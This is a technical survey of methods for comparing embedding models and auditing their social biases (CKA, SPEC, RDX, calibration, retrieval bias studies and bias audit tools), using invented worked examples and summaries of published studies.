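An invented example shows how little these scores can reveal about a social bias. Each of 256 people is described by features with the value +1 or −1. Every feature is +1 for half the people, so its mean is zero. Any two features agree for exactly half the people, so the features are orthogonal. With four people, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) would be two such features. One feature marks which of two social groups a person belongs to.

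Model A represents each person by 100 features, none of which is the group mark. Model B uses the same 100 features plus the group mark. Model C uses 100 other features plus the group mark. Because the features are orthogonal, the formula for CKA reduces to

CKA = shared features / √(features in first model × features in second model)

For A and B this is 100/√(100 × 101), and for B and C it is 1/√(101 × 101).

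| Models | CKA | Can a linear probe read the group? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.995 | not at all from A, perfectly from B |
| B and C | 0.0099 | perfectly from both |

A probe on model B only has to put all its weight on the coordinate with the group mark. In model A, both groups have the same mean vector, so a linear probe can learn nothing, as *LEACE* proved. (A neural network might still recover the group.)

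CKA is so high for A and B because the group mark is only one of 101 features. Two people differ on about 50 of the 100 shared features, and each difference adds 4 to the squared distance between them, which totals about 200. Belonging to different groups adds only 4 more. RSA has the same problem, giving 0.992 with cosine distances and Pearson's correlation instead of Spearman's.

The score also depends on how strongly a model encodes the group. If model B recorded it as +3 and −3, its CKA with model A would drop to 0.74, although the original probe was already perfect. So neither a high nor a low CKA establishes whether a new model has the same biases as the old one.

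An auditor who knows everyone's group can make a more specific comparison by treating the group mark as a model. Its kernel matrix has +1 for people in the same group and −1 for people in different groups. Its CKA is 0 with model A and 0.0995 with models B and C. Like a probe, this comparison only works for groups the auditor has thought of.

### SPEC subtracts one kernel matrix from the other

A single score can't show where two models differ. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, propose a method called SPEC (Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison) that returns the items behind the difference. It starts from

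Λ = (K₁ − K₂) / n

where K₁ and K₂ are the two models' kernel matrices for the same n items. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of Λ. An eigenvector is here a list of weights, one per item, that the matrix only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. A large positive eigenvalue indicates a pattern that the first model groups more strongly than the second, and the items with the largest weights show what the pattern is. Large negative eigenvalues indicate patterns that are stronger in the second model.

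In the worked example, cosine kernels divide each feature's contribution by the number of features in the model. When the auditor subtracts A's matrix from B's, the group mark has an eigenvalue of 1/101, or 0.0099, and each shared feature has one of 1/101 − 1/100, or about −0.0001. The group mark's eigenvalue is therefore 100 times as large in magnitude, although the mark barely affected the CKA score. Its eigenvector has a weight of +1/16 for everyone in one group and −1/16 for everyone in the other. SPEC finds this eigenvector without group labels, but someone has to look at the people with high weights and recognize what they have in common. An auditor should also look at the most negative weights, since here they identify the second group.

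Jalali and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the weights pick out the right items. Suppose the first model keeps a set of items well apart from all the others, while the second model groups that set only weakly. If an eigenvalue is also clearly larger than any that the other items could produce on their own, its eigenvector gives those other items little weight. In symbols,

length of the eigenvector's part outside the set ≤ 2√(ε₁² + ε₂) / γ

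The whole eigenvector has length 1. Here ε₁ bounds the first model's similarities between the set and the other items, ε₂ bounds how strongly the second model groups the set, and γ is the gap between the eigenvalue and the largest eigenvalue from the other items.

The theorem is more useful for tight clusters than for weak tendencies. For either group in the worked example, the right-hand side is at least 14, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though SPEC finds the group mark exactly. Model B places members of the same group only slightly closer together, without forming two separate clusters, and many social biases have the same effect.

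Finding the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix directly takes on the order of n³ steps. SPEC uses a smaller matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues, whose side is d₁ + d₂, the combined length of the two models' vectors. The cost is then on the order of

n(d₁ + d₂)² + (d₁ + d₂)³

which grows only in proportion to the number of items. For 70,000 items and two embeddings of 768 numbers each, this is about 2,000 times fewer steps. A Gaussian kernel needs an approximation that uses random wave functions. With the 2,000 waves that Jalali and colleagues used in their main experiments, the smaller matrix has a side of 8,000, and the saving is about 70-fold.

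### What SPEC found in faces and sentences

One of their comparisons used 70,000 photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset and two image models: CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. CLIP was better at grouping children together, while DINOv2 was better at grouping photographs with a partly visible second person, people in graduation caps, and people in sunglasses.

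To check the last two groups, the researchers averaged the embeddings of four typical photographs, then compared the average with eight other photographs, four from the same group and four random ones. DINOv2 separated them clearly, while CLIP rated some of the random faces as more similar to the average than faces from the group. The test is very small, but it confirms that the eigenvectors reflected a real difference in similarity.

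None of these groups is defined by race or gender, and most are of little social interest. The group of children is an exception, because age is a social attribute. A stronger grouping of children could be useful for filtering photographs and is not a bias in itself, but it is a reason for an auditor to test how CLIP's similarity scores change with age.

The comparison of text models is more relevant to social bias. It used 10,000 descriptions of people, written by GPT-4o, that varied in profession, gender, emotion, action and object. The groups that CLIP formed most strongly relative to the text model RoBERTa were based on objects such as cameras. RoBERTa's strongest groups relative to CLIP were based on profession and gender, and the first contained female firefighters and female carpenters. Someone building a search over job candidates would want to know this before choosing RoBERTa. But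 CLIP's vectors may still reveal gender, since SPEC shows only which model groups a pattern more strongly.

The results also depend on the number of random waves used in the approximation. On a dataset of everyday scenes, the groups were inconsistent at up to 3,000 waves and became clean at 6,000. The main experiments used 2,000, so some of the smaller differences may be artifacts of the approximation.

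SPEC can also put a pattern first that both models have. Suppose a group of photographs has a strength of 0.30 in the first model and 0.20 in the second, and another group has 0.05 in the first and 0 in the second. The differences are 0.10 and 0.05, so SPEC ranks the shared group above the one that only the first model recognizes. Wu, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *KODA*, who include two of SPEC's creators, fix this by looking for the weights x of length 1 that solve

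maximize xᵀK₁x, subject to xᵀK₂x ≤ ε

The limit ε excludes any pattern that is more than weakly present in the second model. With ε at 0.01, KODA would skip the first group and return the second, but both can matter to an auditor. For example, a gender grouping that exists in the old model and is 50% stronger in the new one is worth knowing about, and KODA would leave it out.

### RDX compares ranks

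Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), a method by Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, replaces distances with ranks. For each item i, it ranks all the others by distance, so R_A(i, j) = 1 means that j is i's nearest neighbor in model A. This deals with the problem that distances in different models are on different scales. RDX then computes

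G(i, j) = tanh( γ [R_A(i, j) − R_B(i, j)] / min[R_A(i, j), R_B(i, j)] )

where γ sets how quickly the value approaches its limits of −1 and 1. A negative value means that j ranks closer to i in model A. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among near neighbors. With γ = 1, a pair with rank 1 in A and 101 in B gets −1.00, while a pair with ranks 500 and 600 gets only −0.20.

Finally, RDX uses these values to set the strength of links between items, then groups strongly linked items into clusters. Each cluster contains items that are similar in model A's representation but not in model B's. RDX shows the user a small grid of images from each cluster.

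The researchers first tested whether RDX could recover differences they had created. They trained two networks on handwritten digits, some of them upside down. One network learned to give flipped digits the same labels as normal ones, and the other learned separate labels for them. RDX showed that the first network mixed normal and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s.

Another test, similar to the comparison of models A and B in the worked example, used a bird classifier that described each photograph by its scores on 112 concepts. The researchers removed one concept, "spotted wing", and compared the two versions. RDX returned images showing that the reduced version mixed birds with and without spotted wings. A standard method that extracts concepts from each model separately gave almost the same images for both versions. Such methods, including sparse autoencoders, usually illustrate a concept with the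 images that activate it most, which tend to be clear cases on which both models agree.

RDX also found differences that nobody had planted. DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and gibbons with white chin fur, which its predecessor DINO mixed together. A version of CLIP trained further on nature photographs grouped red maples and silver maples more tightly than the original did.

To score the methods, the researchers counted how often a pair of images in a grid was closer in one model than in the other. RDX scored highest, but it chooses images by almost the same criterion, so the planted differences are better evidence. The researchers had not tried RDX on text. They also had not tried it on more than about 5,000 items, because it needs the distance between every pair of items. They found that only some of the differences between the maple groups matched differences in classification.

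RDX has an optional alignment step that can hide a bias from an audit. Before the comparison, the user can linearly transform one model's vectors to maximize its CKA with the other, so that only more fundamental differences remain. In the worked example, the best transformation of model B multiplies the group mark by zero. This makes the aligned version of B identical to A, so the comparison no longer shows the bias, even though B still has it. An auditor should therefore also run RDX without alignment.

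### Tools for browsing the differences

Interactive tools let a person look for differences between models without settling on a single list of clusters. For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) interviewed 13 people who use embeddings. Eleven of them compared models by picking some items and inspecting their nearest neighbors. Many worried that their choice of items was arbitrary, or that others would see it as cherry-picking. Embedding Comparator therefore calculates how much every item's neighbors overlap between the two models, and first shows the items whose neighbors changed most and least.

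*Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) can compare more than two models. It shows the items as points in a scatter plot, animates the change from one model's layout to the next, and suggests clusters whose neighbors change. For example, when it compared word vectors from different collections of text, words about winemaking had more neighbors related to leisure, such as "tastings" and "Sonoma", in the vectors from Twitter.

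Two-dimensional plots of embeddings are weak evidence because they can't preserve all the distances between vectors with hundreds of coordinates. One person Boggust and colleagues interviewed had stopped using t-SNE, a popular method for making these plots, because "you can tease apart whatever you want" from it. Neighbor lists computed from the original vectors don't have this problem.

### Are models becoming more alike?

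In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they showed that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the capability of the language models. If the hypothesis is true, a bias in one capable model may well exist in others too.

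*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some of this rise was an artifact. CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, by an amount that grows roughly with d/n, the number of coordinates divided by the number of items. More capable models usually have longer vectors, which increases d/n. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which is higher by chance when there are more pairs.

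The worked example has the same problem. If the auditor shuffles the people in model B, pairing each person's vector in A with someone else's in B, the average CKA is still 0.39. Model C's score of 0.0099 with model B is therefore far below chance. A score this low is possible because only 255 such features exist for 256 people, so two people who are alike on most of B's features must differ on most of the others.

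Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling the items many times. They take the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as the threshold τ and compute

calibrated score = max[ (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

If the observed score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.29. When the published score is a maximum over layers, the calibration also uses the maximum over layers in each shuffle.

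They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. Chance has little effect on neighbor overlap because an unrelated model shares on average k/(n − 1) of an item's neighbors, about 1% here. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

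They describe the trend in global similarity as largely gone. That slightly overstates the result for linear CKA, because a correlation of 0.45 still accounts for about 20% of the variation, compared with 74% before calibration. Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose one layer has a score of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, and another layer scores 0.35, which is also its chance level. The maximum score across the two layers is 0.40, but the maximum under shuffling is about 0.35, so the calibrated score is only 0.08. The first layer calibrated by itself would score 0.33.

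This seems to have happened with the LLaMA-1 family of language models. Calibrating the maximum changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated a fixed layer, either the middle or the last one, the trend stayed positive. They conclude only that it is an open question whether models are converging globally.

Koepke and colleagues found that neighbor overlap drops sharply on larger sets of items if k, the number of neighbors compared, stays the same. They concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues replied that keeping k fixed makes the test stricter as the set grows. Ten neighbors are the nearest 1% of 1,000 items but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000, so the comparison depends on much smaller distances. When k grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable for some types of embeddings.

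*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the relations between items from the distances between them, and finds that models converge in these relations across the whole dataset as well as among neighbors. Its global measure uses minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest total length of links. Every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that the models' trees share, so the measure adds little to a comparison of nearest neighbors.

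Models can also be similar because of their design rather than what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. Comparisons therefore need an untrained baseline, but the paper's conclusion goes too far, because trained models can have a lower CKA and still share structure that untrained ones lack. In the speech models that Khaous and Wisniewski studied, for instance, the arrangement of vowels had a median correlation of 0.90 with the vowels' measured acoustics after training, compared with 0.50 in untrained networks.

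The dispute has limited relevance to an audit because all of these studies measure overall similarity, and models A and B have almost perfect overall similarity but different biases. Seshadri and colleagues swapped names on résumés and found that real models still differ.

### Which items to compare

Khaous and Wisniewski think researchers have argued too much about which score to use and too little about which items to include. They tested this on vowels because acousticians can measure how vowels relate to one another without a neural network. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position on a plane. By this standard, a model represents vowels well if the distances between its vowel embeddings match those on the plane.

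Researchers compared 27 representations across 15 languages to measure the advantage of trained speech and audio models over simple measurements of the sound spectrum. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in their data, they repeatedly drew random sets of five categories and calculated the advantage for each set. The advantage they were trying to measure was 0.0545, but two random sets differed by 0.146 on average. The number of categories had no measurable effect on the average advantage. Rules for excluding data also affected the results. In Polish, the spectral measurements were ahead by 0.047 or by 0.002, depending on the minimum length the researchers set for vowel recordings.

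Rankings of models were more stable than the sizes of the differences. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.64 between the rankings from RSA and from Procrustes analysis, which rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's and measures the remaining difference. With sets of five vowels, the correlation fell to 0.31. So the choice of items affects the ranking more than the choice of score does only when there are few items, and the paper's title is too sweeping for larger sets.

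The figures for vowels may not apply to text, but anyone who compares how two models treat occupations using a handful of job titles runs the same risk. Repeating the comparison with other job titles would show how much the result depends on them. Broader categories can also mislead by making poor models look better. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03.

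In the worked example, an auditor who includes only people from one group will miss the bias entirely. The group mark is then the same for everyone, so subtracting the average embedding removes it. After this subtraction, the two models' dot-product kernels are identical. The CKA between models A and B is therefore exactly 1, and SPEC would find no difference either.

### The same vectors can be used differently

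Two systems can have identical kernel matrices and still treat people differently. In the toy hiring model, the company's weights put the man's profile ahead of the woman's. If another company used the same vectors but gave the gender coordinate a weight of 0, the two profiles would tie. The CKA between the two companies' embeddings would still be 1, because the embeddings are the same.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related result about training. When a model learns a task, the change to the weights of its last layer depends on the representation a of an example and on the error e in the model's prediction. For two examples, the similarity of these changes is

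(a · a′) × (e · e′)

If two tasks have no labels in common, their errors involve different outputs, so e · e′ is zero and the training changes are at right angles, even if the representations are identical. When they are identical, a score that uses only the representations gives this pair the same value as a task compared with itself, where the training changes are the same.

The proof is simple, since a score can't reflect information it doesn't use. The result is useful as a warning about using CKA to predict which training data will help with a new task. In one experiment, Sweeney kept the prompt fixed and varied only the word that served as the label. Scores based on representations found the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while a method that also used the errors found it 66.7% of the time. Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is always uninformative,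 and in an image model it had a correlation of 0.43 with the similarity of the training changes.

Networks can also have the same similarity scores and respond differently to unusual inputs. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained some networks to recognize digits in the ordinary way and others with an extra penalty that made individual neurons specialize in particular digits. The average CKA between two ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between an ordinary network and a specialized one, and both kinds were about equally accurate. On heavily blurred digits, however, the ordinary networks were right 31.8% of the time and the specialized ones 28.2%. The difference is small, but the CKA scores did not reveal it. An auditor who compares two models on well-written English CVs could miss a difference that appears only with CVs full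 of spelling mistakes.

A dense retriever is a simpler case, because it ranks documents directly by the similarities in the kernel matrix. If the items include both the queries and the documents, two models with identical matrices return identical results. A CKA of 0.995 does not guarantee this. In model B, which has a group mark that model A lacks, changing only a document's group mark changes its cosine similarity to any query by 2/101, or about 0.02, which is enough to reorder closely matched applicants.

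## Ranking candidate models by measured bias

An organization choosing an embedding model may want the one with the least social bias. Ranking the candidates is harder than finding a bias in one of them, because the scores must be comparable across models.

### Six models and a search of crime reports

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) compares six models for use in police searches. A language model wrote 20 short reports about violent crimes, 20 about property crimes and 10 about neutral events, such as a witness coming forward. Each of the 50 reports had five versions. Four described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one did not mention race. Dutta measured each version's cosine similarity to queries about the same kind of event, such as "Who assaulted someone?" The 20 queries gave 1,800 scores per model.

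The study has two measures of bias:

bias magnitude = highest mean score − lowest mean score among the five race conditions

rank displacement = |rank with a race word − rank without one|

This version of rank displacement has no sign, so it shows how far a report moves but not in which direction.

Across the six models together, adding "Black", "Asian" or "Hispanic" lowered the scores of reports about violent and property crimes, while adding "White" made no significant difference. The largest effect size, for "Asian" in property crimes, was d = 0.068. This is negligible by the usual conventions, but it understates the effect because it divides the average shift (0.0126) by the spread of all the scores (about 0.19), which come from six models with different ranges. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts themselves gives 0.34 (the t-statistic of 10.38 divided by √960, for 960 pairs),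 so the effect is small but fairly consistent.

Dutta concludes that all six models have a significant bias, but the published tests pool the models' scores. The models also can't all have the same highest- and lowest-scoring versions, because then the average bias magnitude of the individual models would equal the magnitude in the pooled scores. For violent and property crimes, the average is 0.0123 and the pooled magnitude is 0.0094.

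| Model | Bias magnitude | Rank displacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |

The models' rankings on the two measures are unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.03. The older OpenAI model, ada-002, is the least biased by one measure and the most biased by the other.

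### How a smaller shift can move a report further

A likely reason is that the models' cosine values fall in different ranges. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across the models. Yet all six ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the human ratings.

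Part of the difference comes from the constant τ in the training loss. E5's scores lie between about 0.7 and 1 because its developers set τ to 0.01, as they explain in the online discussion *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*. With that setting, a match that scores only 0.05 higher than another text gets about 148 (e⁵) times as much weight in the loss. Training therefore does little to push the scores further apart.

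The evidence about ada-002 is more anecdotal. In the blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold*, five words, including "apple" and "Jamaica", had an average similarity of about 0.85 with ada-002 and 0.43 with OpenAI's newer models. A high average alone would not affect rankings, but a user on OpenAI's developer forum also reported, in *Semantic Textual Similarity*, that ada-002's scores vary much less than those of other companies' models.

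Each of Dutta's lists for violent or property crimes contains 100 texts. If their scores lie evenly across a range of 0.06, adjacent scores are 0.0006 apart, and a shift of 0.0043 moves a report about seven places. If the range is 0.35, adjacent scores are 0.0035 apart, and a larger shift of 0.0063 moves a report about two places. Dutta does not report the actual ranges. The ranges here are hypothetical and chosen to fit the results for the two OpenAI models, so they show only that a difference in spread could explain those results.

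Averaging could be another reason. If "Black" raised the scores of half the reports by 0.02 and lowered the rest by 0.02, the means would not change, although many reports would move. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) traces disagreements between other fairness measures to similar choices in how researchers set them up.

The version without a race is also one word shorter than the others. Rank displacement is always measured from that version, so it includes the effect of adding any word. The extra word has little effect on bias magnitude in the pooled results. Leaving out the version without a race would lower the range for property crimes from 0.068 to about 0.061 standard deviations, and for violent crimes the "White" version scored highest anyway. Rank displacement could be affected more, because moves in opposite directions do not cancel. An auditor can measure the effect of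 the extra word by adding versions with a neutral word, such as "a local person", and by comparing the race versions with one another.

The displacements are also inflated because all five versions of a report compete in the same list. Even if a race word hardly changes the score, the five versions must take different places. When they are adjacent, the four with a race word are on average 1.5 to 2.5 places from the one without. The displacement of 1.82 for text-embedding-3-small is therefore about what the design produces by itself. In a real database, which has only one version of each report, adding a race word might hardly change a report's rank with this model.

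### Other rankings based on raw cosines

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) uses 99,000 biographies to compare models for hiring. For each profession, it averages the cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treats a higher average as less bias. This favors models that give high scores to everything. Suppose one model averages 0.90 between men's and women's biographies and 0.95 between biographies of the same gender, while another averages 0.60 for both. Only the first model separates the genders, yet it would be ranked as less biased. Subtracting the same-gender average would fix this, though the comparison would still need to account for the spread of each model's similarity scores.

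*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared how much closer occupations lie to "woman" than to "man", and to "girl" than to "boy", in nine models. The largest gap was about 0.200 in Cohere's model, for "homemaker", but only 0.035 in AI21's, for "nurse". Some of that difference may arise because the models' similarity scores have different ranges. Llama 2 placed every occupation closer to the female words, which may reflect where it places "woman" and "girl" in general. Subtracting its average gap would show which occupations lean female compared with the others. The study also included the Chinese-language version of a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which may be why "sheriff" was among that model's most female-leaning occupations.

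Dividing a gap by a model's spread never changes the gap's sign, so scaling cannot help when two word pairs give opposite results. For example, Cohere's model placed "lawyer" closer to "man" than to "woman" but closer to "girl" than to "boy". In such cases, the auditor needs more word pairs.

Cosine similarity rarely needs to be replaced with another measure, but comparing its raw values across models is a mistake. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models. Rank-based measures did better when a few directions held most of the variation in the vectors, but cosine was the best choice for models with more evenly spread vectors, including the models companies commonly use for retrieval.

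### Training data and bias in 131 models

The effect size d avoids the problem of ranges by dividing by each model's own spread, but it still does not show how large a difference is. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports d for 131 CLIP models on 26 association tests. The tests measure whether images or words for one group are closer to pleasant material than those for another. They cover race, gender and age, as well as flowers versus insects and musical instruments versus weapons. A positive d means that the model's association is in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people. For gender, they expected a more pleasant association with women.

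Ghate and colleagues used a regression to estimate how d depends on the choice of training data, the amount of data, the model's design and its number of parameters. Only the choice of training data had a significant effect. Compared with models trained on a dataset called CC12M, those trained on eight other families of datasets had a d 0.31 to 0.61 higher, which is a lot for a measure that can't exceed 2. CC12M's creators had replaced people's names with the word "person", which Ghate and colleagues suggest may have reduced its bias.

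The highest coefficient, 0.608, was for DFN, a dataset in which a neural network selected the image-caption pairs to improve performance. CommonPool and DataComp, which used simpler filters, had coefficients of 0.399 and 0.360. Ghate and colleagues conclude that automated filtering makes social biases worse. But the regression estimates a single effect per dataset across all the tests, including the one on flowers and insects. Better captions would probably strengthen that harmless association too, so the coefficients may overstate the increase in social bias.

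The correlations between d and performance on 35 image tasks are a reason to take this possibility seriously. They were positive for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82) and for flowers and insects (0.44 to 0.69), whether the tests used images, text or both. For race, the correlation was 0.35 when the test used only images, but mostly not significant in other versions. For gender, it was −0.51 when the test compared images of people with words and −0.27 when it used only text. In those two versions, the better models associated men more strongly with pleasant things relative to women. The results do not support a general rule that better models have stronger social biases.

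The direction of the bias also depended on the kind of material. On average, the models associated pleasantness with older people in images and with younger people in text. A company that tests only names could therefore choose a different model than a company that tests photographs. Training data can help a buyer decide which models to test first, but it can't replace testing on the material the system will use.

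### Ten audit tools without a common ranking

Bias measures often disagree outside embeddings too. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, applied ten audit tools to ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tools test for gender bias about occupations in what the models write. For example, one has a model choose between equally qualified candidates, and another has it describe people. Eight tools detected bias, but the other two detected almost none because the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

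To check whether the eight tools agreed on which models were more biased, the researchers used Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of tools and n the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tools, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. If three tools rank three models 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3, the totals are 4, 6 and 8, so S is 8 and W is 96/216 ≈ 0.44.

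For the eight tools, W was 0.07 (p = 0.83), below the 0.12 that random rankings would give on average. The calculation covers nine models and excludes Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to choose between candidates. A W above 0.23 would have been significant, and that threshold corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.12 between tools. Guey and colleagues warn that the test could still miss weak agreement.

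Most of the tools were unreliable on these models. When Guey and colleagues split a tool's questions in half, the two halves often ranked the models differently. Only two tools had a reliability above 0.5, where 1 is perfect. The models may have been too similar for sets of 12 to 40 questions to separate, so the researchers added six weaker models. One tool, Marked Personas, rose in reliability from 0.39 to 0.71, but the tools' rankings still did not agree (W = 0.13). The researchers take this as evidence that the tools measure different things.

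That conclusion is plausible, but the added models support it less than they seem to. Even if two tools measure the same thing, their expected correlation is √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. With the extra models, BiasLab's reliability was still only 0.22 and OpinionQA's 0.13, so their expected correlation would be 0.17. Two other tools had no usable reliability.

The direction of the results is better evidence. Models favored women when they had to choose a candidate, with an average score of −0.37 (negative scores indicate a preference for women), but followed male stereotypes when they described people freely, with a score of 0.57. No single ranking can reflect both behaviors, which is a problem for buyers and regulators who rely on audit scores.

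More questions would make each tool more reliable. To raise reliability from r to a target t, an auditor has to multiply the number of questions by

k = t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

Marked Personas has a reliability r of 0.392, so reaching 0.8 would take 6.2 times as many questions, or 248 instead of 40. BiasLab would need about 1,000. These estimates are rough because the reliabilities are uncertain. More questions would not help two tools agree if they measure different things.

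### Do tests of embeddings agree any better?

Earlier studies found similar disagreements among measures of bias in embeddings, which Guey and colleagues did not test. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of testing language models such as BERT. The study measured the gender bias of 20 random sets of professions using different sentence templates. If the templates were neutral, they should all have ranked the sets in much the same order.

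Templates meant to be neutral did not give consistent scores when the test used BERT's vector for the whole sentence. "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words, but their scores had a correlation of −0.07. For two other templates, "The … is a person" and "It is the …", the correlation was −0.48. The templates agreed much better when the test used only the vector of the word in the gap, which raised the first correlation to 0.86. An auditor of a retriever usually can't make that choice, because the search uses a vector for the whole text. Current embedding models may still give more consistent scores than BERT.

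Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found that the ranking of models also depends on the measure used. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, they tested six sets of word vectors with the same 58,264 words. They counted stereotyped answers to 95 analogies and used WEAT to look for ten stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and social background.

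| Vectors | Stereotyped analogies (of 95) | Stereotypes found by WEAT (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 24 | 1 |
| word2vec | 19 | 4 |
| GloVe | 17 | 3 |
| BERT | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 1 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 4 | 3 |

The vectors from spaCy, a language-processing library, gave the most stereotyped analogies, but they showed only one stereotype on WEAT and had the smallest average position along the gender direction. Dutta also tested all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose analogies suggest little bias, but it showed three stereotypes on WEAT.

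Low scores can also come from poor vectors. GPT-2 gave few stereotyped analogies, but many of its answers made no sense. For ethnicity, its words had the largest average position along the bias direction of any set. If its vectors form a narrow cone that points partly along that direction, every word would get a high score, whatever its meaning. Its most disability-biased words included "excavators" and "quartered", which supports this possibility.

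The choice of seed words also mattered. Caliskan and colleagues had found a strong association between gender and career in the same word2vec vectors, using men's and women's names. Dwyer and colleagues used words such as "he" and "she" and found no significant association. Their results support their conclusion that no single measure captures all of the bias. Using several measures helps only if the auditor decides beforehand how to handle conflicting results. Otherwise, a seller could pick the measure on which its model does best.

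### Comparing models for a named use

Suppose an employer wants a model for searching CVs and will show recruiters the top ten results. The auditor should test every candidate model with the same job advertisements, CVs and name swaps, including swaps between names from the same group as a control. Each model also needs the input format it was trained with. E5, for example, expects "query:" before a search and "passage:" before a document, and leaving these out could make it look worse than it is.

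To make the shifts comparable, the auditor can divide each by the spread of the model's scores for that query q:

scaled shift = [s(q, d′) − s(q, d)] / standard deviation of q's scores over all the CVs

In the invented example with evenly spread scores, the standard deviations are 0.017 for the narrow range and 0.10 for the wide one. Dividing each shift by its model's standard deviation turns 0.0043 into 0.25 and 0.0063 into 0.06, which reverses the order of the two models. The auditor should average the signed scaled shifts to see which group gains, and their absolute values to see how unstable the scores are. The test should use the CVs that the system will search. Adding hundreds of irrelevant CVs would widen the spread and make every shift look smaller, without making it easier for a CV to stay in the top ten.

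Calibration also puts models on one scale. Tacheny fitted an increasing function for each model that translates its cosines into human similarity ratings. Calibration reduced the average difference between two models' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to less than 0.08. On two datasets that people had rated under other instructions, the calibrated scores no longer matched the ratings, but the models remained comparable with one another. An employer would need human ratings of CVs and job advertisements to use this method. Because a strictly increasing function keeps all scores in the same order, calibration does not change rank displacement.

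The next step is to check whether a difference between two models could be due to the particular names and CVs used. A cluster bootstrap does this by resampling names and CV templates, calculating both models' bias on each draw, and recording the difference. If the middle 95% of these differences includes zero, the audit has not shown which model is more biased. Many candidates may end up tied, as most did in the test of nine models on synthetic CVs. The apparent winner also needs a test on new names and CVs. Two models need separate tests even if their CKA is near 1.

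A model that gave every CV the same vector would have no bias, but it would be useless for search. The auditor should therefore report retrieval quality beside bias, for example with NDCG@10. This score adds up the relevance of the first ten results, each divided by log₂(rank + 1), and then divides the total by the total for the best possible order. If the only relevant CV is third instead of first, the NDCG@10 is 1/log₂(4) = 0.5.

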